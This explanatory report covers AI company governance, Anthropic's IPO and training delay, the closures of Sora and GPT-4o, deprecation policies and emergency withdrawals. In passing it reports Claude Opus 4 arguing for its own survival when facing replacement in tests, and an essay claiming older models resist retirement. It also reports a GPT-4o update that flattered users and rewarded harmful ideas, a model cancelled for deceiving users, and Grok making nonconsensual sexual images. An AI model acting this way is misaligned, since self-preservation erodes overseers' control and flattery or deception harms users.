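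OpenAI's arrangement has practical weaknesses. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) relies on the company's staff to report test results, and when OpenAI reorganised, every committee member except the chair also sat on the company's board. OpenAI has never announced that the SSC stopped a launch. That could mean that executives withdraw doubtful models before the committee has to act, or that the committee rarely objects. The rule about shareholders' interests is also hard to enforce, because a director who broke it by supporting a launch when a funding round was about to close could easily give another reason.

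The two attorneys general can press OpenAI to keep its commitments, but a member of the public who thinks the SSC approved a dangerous model has no comparable right.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. This status lets directors forgo profit but does little to make them do so. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue the directors for failing to balance profit and purpose, and courts give informed, disinterested directors wide discretion. Anthropic told investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

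Anthropic has had five classes of shares since it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes them.

| Holder | Class | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | F (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Public investors, and founders and staff who own ordinary shares | A | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
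| Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | N | Generally none |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Votes on a few special matters |

The 50.1% stays fixed however many new shares Anthropic issues. Dario Amodei cannot use it alone, because each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC and a majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can direct it. If the founders can't reach a majority, their vote generally follows how ordinary shareholders voted, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so public investors have a say on general matters mainly when the founders are divided.

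The founders' control can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. A 450-day period then begins, after which the company takes back the special share without payment. The trust would keep its power to appoint directors, and ordinary shareholders would decide the rest.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023 and is designed to have five trustees. Nasdaq's rules treat the company as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. But the trustees don't run the business or set its strategy, and they cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. To stop a launch against his wishes, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who would overrule or dismiss him. That is a serious threat over several months,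 but a poor way to stop a launch that is only days away.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a single release but cannot choose the company's directors. The Foundation's full board chooses them. thezvi regards Anthropic's trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy gave the trust a more direct role in release decisions than its shares do.

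Much therefore depends on the founders, whom shareholders can't vote out for either delaying or rushing a model. The founders told investors that Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

The founders also own many ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 245,259,100 for Amodei, including some options. At the closing price on 30 November, these were worth about $26.1 billion, so a 10% fall would cost him $2.6 billion on paper. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive but doesn't remove their interest in a high share price, because it would also increase the value of their donations.

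### Ordinary control at Google and Meta

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have no trust or foundation above them. Their founders hold special shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Neither company has a public-benefit purpose in its charter, though American courts seldom second-guess directors who delay a product for what they believe is the company's long-term good.

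| Company | Who chooses the directors | Check on a launch from outside management |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The SSC can halt it |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses a majority; the founders' vote decides the other seats | The trust can replace directors |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with two founders holding most votes | The ordinary board |
| Meta | Shareholders, with one founder holding most votes | The ordinary board |

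DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Google DeepMind's internal councils that review dangerous models therefore work for the company whose launches they examine.

Alphabet and Meta can more easily afford to hold a model back than Anthropic can, because advertising pays for most of what they do, while Anthropic depends on AI for nearly all its revenue. A founder with a majority of the votes and a profitable advertising business may have more freedom to delay a release than a chief executive answerable to a trust, but nobody can force that founder to delay. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, the company had spent years resisting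 shareholder activists who raised the subject at its annual meetings.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the prospectus on 26 October, with more than 90 pages on risks. In that section, the company admitted that it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release and may get this wrong.

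In one of the warnings, Anthropic wrote that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that didn't adopt similar limits. In another, it said that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company then disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. NDTV called this a halt in its headline and opening, but Anthropic described a later start in the filing.

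Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as a step towards better alignment as well as better security. According to Tech Trenches, the same fact was presented first to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as an act of leadership. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the one given to investors is better evidence that there really was a delay, because of the law that applies to statements made to investors.

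Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, can sue if the registration statement contained a false or misleading statement about something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they show that they checked with reasonable care, and a deliberate falsehood can be a crime. Investors can also sue over an essay by the chief executive of a listed company, but they generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

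American courts have also found that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Once Anthropic had decided on the delay, a general warning that it might postpone training would have been legally risky. This probably explains why the filing mentioned a single scheduling decision.

The law gives readers more reason to believe the disclosed delay than the forecasts of lost revenue. A company can be sued for omitting a risk but takes little risk by including an unnecessary warning, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such long lists are common. The warning that safety could slow Anthropic down doesn't show how much delay the company expected or would accept.

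### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The prices around that date make the rise much weaker evidence that investors welcomed the caution.

| Date | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading began | Price in the offering | $83.00 |
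| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November | Close | $97.17 |
| 25 November | Lowest price that day | $73.85 |
| 27 November | Last close before the announcement | $91.88 |
| 30 November | Opening price | $96.62 |
| 30 November | Close | $106.45 |
| 3 December | Close | $121.04 |

The main difficulty is that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on 30 November. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares in it whatever their managers think of the company, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* notes that this demand can push prices up. Many of these funds buy near the close. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and more than twice that at the end of the day, which fits index buying but doesn't prove it.

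Index buying doesn't always raise a share price, because other investors can anticipate it and sell. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the index in July. Subtracting an "index effect" from the 15.9% therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of the essay. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) also mentions a general rebound in AI shares.

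The rise is less impressive when compared with the week before it. Between the low of 25 November, reported in *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), and the close two days later, the shares gained 24% without any announcement about training. The prospectus had also already disclosed the delay, so any investors who thought it would cost the company money could have allowed for that when they decided what to pay in the offering.

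A proper test would compare Anthropic's share price with those of similar companies, minute by minute, around the time the essay appeared, but even that would cover only one event. The price does show that investors didn't rush to sell, though not what they thought of a six-week delay.

### Do investors want speed or caution?

The case that investors push for speed rests mainly on incentives. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Yeni Şafak reports that its expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion by late October. Slower growth and a lower valuation give a company reason to want its next model soon. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic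 was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

Financial pressure can also affect safety without changing a launch date. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. If that share fell, safety testing would become less thorough even if every launch stayed on schedule.

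Direct evidence that investors have demanded earlier launches is harder to find. No investor is publicly known to have told OpenAI or Anthropic to bring forward any of the main releases of 2026. Such conversations would be private, and executives who know what their investors want may act on it without being told.

The clearest documented objection from investors was to adult mode itself, not to a delay or restriction. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models immediately called into question whether AI companies could grow as planned. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers as ways a safety failure could hurt shareholders. It also advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards slow product releases, so the same investor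 may worry about both safety failures and delays.

OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026 but later postponed its listing. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in a September interview, citing the work that safety and alignment would require. He called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. The company's stated reason is consistent with the timing, since the interview came in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

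But OpenAI had been leaning towards a later date before the breach. In June, after SpaceX's shares had dropped sharply following their own listing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026). In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she did not rule out an earlier date. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it had no urgent need for the money, and waiting would let it see how the market received Anthropic. Safety may have decided the matter, but OpenAI already had strong commercial reasons to wait.

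A stock market listing could have made OpenAI more or less cautious. Public investors would have expected regular growth, but the company would have had to disclose serious incidents and pauses in its prospectus or risk lawsuits. OpenAI wrote in June that some of the things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company, but it didn't say which things.

Anthropic has tried to use commercial pressure to promote safety. Its 2023 policy barred the release of certain models until adequate safeguards were ready. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in May 2025 that the company argued this gave it a financial reason to finish the safeguards on time, since customers might otherwise leave. The idea is sound as long as the company keeps the rule. A company in a hurry can build the safeguards faster, but it may find it cheaper to lower the standard or rewrite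 a voluntary policy.

Investors' attitudes seem to depend on who would bear the loss. The possible profit from adult mode was small, and any scandal would have damaged OpenAI itself. The profit from a flagship model is enormous, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who own no shares. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, so damage beyond the value of the company does not add to their losses. thezvi makes a similar point in comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Shareholders therefore have good reason to fear a lawsuit or the loss of many customers, but much less reason, as investors, to fear a catastrophe.

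## Closing a product in stages: Sora and GPT-4o

A company can close a product that people still use to cut its spending or free up computing power for something else. If it has time to plan, it usually closes the product in stages, with several end dates. OpenAI announced two such closures in the first three months of 2026. It ended Sora, its video app, and removed GPT-4o, a model some users had grown deeply attached to, from ChatGPT.

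### The parts of a planned closure

OpenAI starts by announcing when a model will shut down, a step it calls deprecation. The model still works until then, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown dates.

The company can then turn away new customers while it continues to serve existing ones. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service this way. The service lets customers train a model further on their own data. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI barred organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July, it barred those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and the models they have already trained will work until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on.

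A service can also become read-only before it closes. OpenAI scheduled this for Evals, a platform where developers tested how well models did their tasks. Customers could view their existing tests but not change them from 31 October 2026, and the platform was due to close on 30 November.

Customers need to be able to export their data and to know when the company will delete the rest. They also need a replacement. For most retired models, OpenAI recommends a newer one, and switching can be as simple as changing the model's name in a program, though the new model may answer differently. The company also has to settle what it owes, including refunds, unused credits and contracts with partners who made plans around the product.

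### Why business customers get more time

Someone who chats with a model can switch to its successor the same day, but a business that uses the model through an API has written the model's name into software that may serve thousands of customers. Once Anthropic retires a model, for example, requests to it fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Before then, the business has to find every program that uses the model, test the replacement on its own tasks and rewrite any instructions that no longer work.

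The developer also has a commercial reason to give customers time, because it will struggle to sell them the next model if it breaks their software at short notice.

Business customers can keep older models for longer, even inside ChatGPT. When OpenAI removed its GPT-5 models from the chatbot on 13 February 2026, companies on the Enterprise plan kept them for six more days, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Large organisations and universities can also switch some older models back on for a limited period while they finish projects, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. In October OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT subscribers but left it in the API, Business Today reported in *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*.

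### Sora's timetable

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Launched the Sora 2 model and a standalone app |
| 11 December 2025 | Announced the agreement with Disney |
| 12 March 2026 | Added longer videos and higher resolution to the API |
| 13 March | Closed the first version of Sora to users in the US |
| 19 March | Added a video editor to the app and website |
| 23 March | Published a guide to using Sora safely |
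| 24 March | Announced the closure |
| 26 April | Closed the app and website |
| 24 September | Closed the API |
| No date given | Deletes the remaining user data |

OpenAI kept both closing dates. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* confirms that the app and website closed on 26 April, and its *Video generation with Sora* confirms 24 September as the end date for the API and the Sora 2 models. App users therefore had 33 days from the announcement, and developers had 184.

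The announcement gave the public no dates, and Axios reported that day that OpenAI had not yet set an exact timeline. According to OpenAI's list of deprecations, however, the company notified developers of the September date on 24 March.

Events in Sora's last two weeks suggest that few people at OpenAI knew it would be closed. TechInformed lists new API features and an editor that appeared days before the closure. When OpenAI ended the first version of Sora in the US, it promised in *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026* that Sora 2 would be the only video tool "available going forward". Eleven days later, it announced the end of Sora 2. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* concluded from the safety guide of 23 March that the company had decided in a hurry. But Disney Tourist Blog, citing Reuters, reports that executives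 had been debating Sora's future for some time. They may not have told the staff who were still improving the product.

Users had longer to export their work than the first warnings implied. OpenAI urged people to download their videos before the app closed, and according to The Decoder, it had not decided whether to offer a final export period afterwards. In late August, four months after the closure, users could still request an export and get an email when it was ready. OpenAI promised to delete everything permanently after any final export period but still gave no date. The delay helps people who missed the deadline, but it is less welcome to those who put their own faces into videos and want OpenAI to delete them.

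Customers with unused credits can spend them on the programming tool Codex, which is of little use to someone who only made videos. Developers had a harder problem, because OpenAI offered no equivalent API. Six months is enough to switch to a newer model from the same company, but a business that built its product on Sora had to find another supplier and perhaps redesign the product.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

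OpenAI cited focus and computing power as its reasons for giving up Sora as a consumer product. It also told Axios that Sora's research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world, with the aim of improving robots.

Press reports give some idea of the cost. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, puts Sora's losses at about $1 million a day. Its daily users peaked near 1 million and then fell by more than half. If the loss stayed the same while the number of users fell to 500,000, each user cost OpenAI:

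$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = $2 a day, or about $60 a month

That is three times the price of a $20 ChatGPT subscription. The estimate is rough, since the two figures may come from different months and some of the loss may come from the API, but it shows why OpenAI would want to close the app quickly. At $1 million a day, even the 33 days of notice cost about $33 million.

However, a loss of about $365 million a year was small for a company that raised $122 billion in the same month. The shortage of computing power explains the decision better, because OpenAI wanted the chips for coding tools and business products.

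Fortune (2026) linked the closure to OpenAI's efforts to contain spending before a possible stock-market listing. This is a plausible additional reason, because a company preparing to show investors its accounts has good cause to drop a product that is losing money and users. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win attention, and perhaps advertising money, from TikTok, YouTube and Meta. OpenAI could have pointed investors to future advertising revenue if the audience had kept growing. Michael Traube, a lawyer judging from outside the company, also thought that Sora's limited upside and the shift towards productivity tools had driven the decision, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*.

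Complaints about deepfakes and copyright probably mattered less. Sora had alarmed Hollywood from the start, when users filled the app with famous characters and realistic videos of dead celebrities. In October 2025 OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. But the company kept adding features until five days before the announcement and sold the same models to developers for another six months, which suggests it didn't think they were too dangerous to offer.

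The argument is stronger for the models than for the app. The API blocked depictions of real people and the use of copyrighted characters and music, whereas the app let users put themselves in videos and share them. Moderating such a social network takes staff and computing power, so the complaints may have added to the cost even if they were not decisive. OpenAI has not cited the complaints as a reason.

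### The Disney agreement

The agreement with Disney that OpenAI announced in December 2025 was to last three years. Sora users would be able to make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, and Disney would show a selection of the videos on Disney+. The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters, but not actors' faces or voices. Disney also planned to buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares, use OpenAI's API for its own products and give ChatGPT to its employees.

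Bloomberg reported that the deal involved no cash fee for the licence. Disney was to receive warrants, which are rights to buy more OpenAI shares at a set price. Its reward therefore depended on OpenAI's future value, so it had a reason to care whether Sora was a good use of OpenAI's money.

Disney had little warning of the closure. Its staff met with OpenAI to discuss Sora's future and heard the news 30 minutes after the meeting ended, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. The source called it "a big rug-pull". Publicly, Disney thanked OpenAI for a "constructive collaboration" and said it would keep working with AI platforms.

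The two companies had little to undo, because no money had changed hands. The December announcement made the deal subject to final contracts and approval by both boards, and two people told Reuters that it never closed. If Disney had already bought shares in OpenAI, it would have owned part of a company that no longer had a use for its characters in video, and it might have claimed compensation for the rest of the three years. Some of the plan could have survived without Sora, since the licence also covered still images in ChatGPT, but OpenAI said that the companies were winding down the partnership.

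OpenAI gave Sora's API customers six months' notice because it had a published practice of warning developers. Disney, which planned to invest $1 billion, got half an hour's notice. OpenAI had not yet signed a final contract with Disney that could have promised it the same warning.

### People whom Sora videos had already harmed

One criticism of the closure is that it gave no redress to people already harmed. OpenAI's guidance on the shutdown covers exports, refunds, credits and deletion for its customers, but offers nothing to people who appear in someone else's fake video. OpenAI may handle their complaints through other channels.

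Closing Sora also didn't remove its videos from circulation. Users had spent months downloading clips and posting them on other networks, and OpenAI then encouraged them to export everything they had made. That was fair to the many users whose videos were harmless, but it also let people with abusive videos keep them.

Routine deletion could also make it harder for a victim to sue, because OpenAI's servers may hold the best evidence of who made a video and when. A careful closure plan would let people who are not customers report a video, and would keep the relevant records until someone had dealt with the report. OpenAI has not announced either step for Sora.

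### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users disliked the change, and OpenAI brought the model back for subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that requests from paying customers led the company to reverse its decision within 24 hours.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it gave 15 days' notice and explained its decision. Subscribers had told the company they needed time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust how friendly they were. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

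That 0.1% could still be 800,000 people, since OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users the previous October. The company may also have counted people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. If so, the share among those who could choose it would be higher. GPT-4o was no longer the default, so the people who still used it had picked it deliberately. An average over all users doesn't show how much a small group can lose when a product closes.

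Users protested again before the February date, partly because they found the newer model cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). This time OpenAI kept to its plan. Restoring GPT-4o in August had given the company six months to copy the qualities people missed, and most users had stopped using it by February.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o led OpenAI to restore it, but was also a reason to retire it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's manner as complacent and people-pleasing, and OpenAI had already withdrawn an April 2025 update that made it flatter users. A warm, agreeable chatbot can comfort a lonely person, but it may also agree with a delusion or make it easier to avoid other people. Several of the lawsuits over users' deaths concern conversations with GPT-4o.

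OpenAI did not mention any of this as a reason. It cited usage and better alternatives in its announcement, so outsiders are inferring, reasonably, that it retired GPT-4o because the model was harmful. With lawsuits pending, OpenAI had a strong legal motive not to describe its own model as dangerous, so its silence is weak evidence for or against that inference.

A company in this position will hurt some users whatever it does. Keeping the model lets more people become attached, so a later closure hurts more of them, but removing it abruptly, as OpenAI did in August, may distress the users the company is worried about. Giving users long notice and some support is probably the least harmful course, and two weeks was short by that standard. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it was working on a version of ChatGPT that would give adults more freedom. That plan included the adult mode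 it shelved two months later.

Developers kept access to GPT-4o far longer than ChatGPT users did. OpenAI shut down one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, on 17 February 2026, after three months' notice, and another on 23 October. The last versions leave the API on 14 January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A user with some technical skill could therefore keep talking to a version of GPT-4o by paying for API access.

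### How much notice developers promise

| Models | Notice | After the end date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models in the API | At least 6 months | The model is unavailable, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
| OpenAI, specialised versions | At least 3 months | As above |
| OpenAI, previews | As little as 2 weeks | As above |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
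| Google, Gemini API | An earliest possible date for each model | Requests fail, or for some models go to a newer one |

OpenAI gave Sora's API customers exactly the six months' notice it now promises for general models. The September date looks like the earliest the policy would allow, rather than a judgement about how long video companies needed.

OpenAI reserves the right to act faster for safety or legal reasons, in which case it will give as much notice as it reasonably can. Its minimum notice periods cover only the API, so they did not apply to ChatGPT's users, who lost GPT-4o after 15 days' notice.

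Anthropic tends to give little more than its minimum notice. Every retirement it has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, whereas Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 had about six months. Anthropic also lists a date before which it will not retire each current model, typically a year after launch. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, will stay available until at least 9 November 2027. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service have to check those companies' retirement schedules.

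Redirecting requests, as Google does, is the most convenient approach and perhaps the riskiest. From 1 December 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash answers requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Software that sends these requests keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost may change. A programmer will notice failed requests at once, but a gradual change in how a program sorts medical records or job applications could go unnoticed for months.

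### Anthropic's promises about retired models

A retired model can return as long as somebody keeps its weights, and Sora may be an example. In October 2026 The Information reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a film-technology start-up co-founded by Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead, and the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the start-up would get the weights themselves.

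In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic publicly promises to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model its staff use significantly from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, to record any preferences the model has about future models, and to keep the transcript with a report. It does not promise to act on those preferences.

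Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and it sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes future models will behave better if retirement is less final. The fourth reason, which the company calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

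A trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced mostly neutral answers about retirement, along with requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a model. Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for users losing a model. Such a page would be useful whether or not chatbots have an inner life, and ChatGPT's users could have benefited from something similar in February.

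Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and to API customers who request it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the model also expressed a wish in the interview to keep writing, so the company set up a newsletter for its weekly essays. Staff review the essays before posting but do not edit them. The Decoder treated the newsletter as a sign that Anthropic cannot stop humanising its models.

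Keeping a model available helps users more than preserving its weights, which nobody outside the company can use. It also costs more. Anthropic says the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number, and it has not promised to treat other models as it treated Opus 3. Storing weights is comparatively cheap, though the company has to protect them from theft for as long as it keeps them.

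Some critics think the promises don't go far enough. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement. The data show much less aversion in newer models, and she suspects this is an unhealthy adaptation to how companies treat them. The group's founders had not reviewed the essay.

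Other explanations fit the evidence at least as well. Anthropic has said that it trains models to respond more positively to such situations, so calmer answers may show that the training worked. They could also mean that newer models have learned which answers their developers prefer. Anthropic also warns that an interview's setting can bias a model's replies. Interviews are therefore weak evidence of a model's preferences, if it has any, and tests of what models do when they face replacement are a better guide to the safety risk.

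## Withdrawing or restricting a product after harm or protest

A company that plans a closure can give users weeks or months to prepare. In an emergency, users may get no notice because the product is already hurting people or a government has ordered the company to act.

### How an emergency withdrawal works

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a procedure for such emergencies, adapted from the way companies respond to computer break-ins. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model after launch. The researchers, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that even careful developers need a plan for making corrections, because tests before launch miss some dangers and users later find ways to make a model more capable than it was during testing.

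A withdrawal starts when the developer learns of a possible problem from its own monitoring, a rush of complaints, a news report or a call from an official. Staff then check whether the danger is real and how serious it is. If they react to every alert, false alarms wear them out and they start to ignore real ones. Once they have confirmed the problem, they stop the harm from spreading and then repair the cause. Stopping the spread can be as quick as closing one user's account, while a repair may require changing the model and testing it for new faults. Finally, the developer decides whether to restore the service and works out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

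For containment, O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction, which a developer can combine:

- It can restrict users, by banning some accounts or admitting only approved ones.
- It can limit how often people use the model, for example by capping the prompts they send in an hour.
- It can restrict what the model does, by filtering its outputs or disabling a feature.
- It can forbid certain uses, such as those where a failure could cost lives.
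- It can shut the model down, for a time or for good.

In this scheme, returning to an earlier version mainly gives customers something to use while the newer model is off. It helps only if the older version doesn't have the same fault.

A developer's ability to restrict or withdraw a model depends largely on what it prepared beforehand, including who may order a shutdown. The paper cites Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a security team shuts down a model while the chief executive is asleep, because the written plan allows it. Contracts also need to permit sudden restrictions, or customers may bring claims against the developer for lost service.

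Early chatbots were easy to withdraw. Microsoft took down Tay, which had posted abusive messages, after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. Few people had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate longer to withdraw models that other businesses depended on.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

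In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered people and also encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

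The fault came partly from how OpenAI trained the update. For the reinforcement learning, the company had added a reward score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main reward score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

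Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company launched it.

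| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving; changed its standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI contained much of the harm within hours by changing the standing instructions, which the model reads before every conversation. The full reversal took longer because OpenAI had to keep the service stable while it replaced the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a shutdown would have been very disruptive. OpenAI could avoid one because it had a tested earlier version ready.

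OpenAI then changed its criteria for launches. It had mostly used its tests for faults such as deception to track progress, rather than to block a launch directly. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the user metrics looked good. It also planned tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for interested users and fuller announcements of small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

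The new criteria may help explain why OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 partly because it deceived users. Under them, testers' hunches will sometimes wrongly delay a good update, but a few days' delay does little harm when the update is a routine change to a chatbot's personality.

OpenAI's account is believable because it embarrasses the company. OpenAI volunteered that it had launched despite a warning, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

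### Grok's images of real people

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in bikinis. The victims were mostly women, but some images showed children. Grok, whose maker xAI also owns X, often posted the results publicly. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January.

About a week later, the company imposed its first limit, restricting image creation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. According to DW, this was meant to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Payment makes a user easier to identify, but a subscriber could still have made the same picture of the same victim.

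By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation into X. California's attorney general began investigating xAI shortly before the company announced its second set of limits, according to a report carried by LexisNexis.

That announcement came on 14 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the restriction applied to everyone on X, including subscribers. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was, but generating new images of real people in such clothing would be blocked only where it was illegal. X also said it would remove posts containing sexual images of children or nonconsensual nudity.

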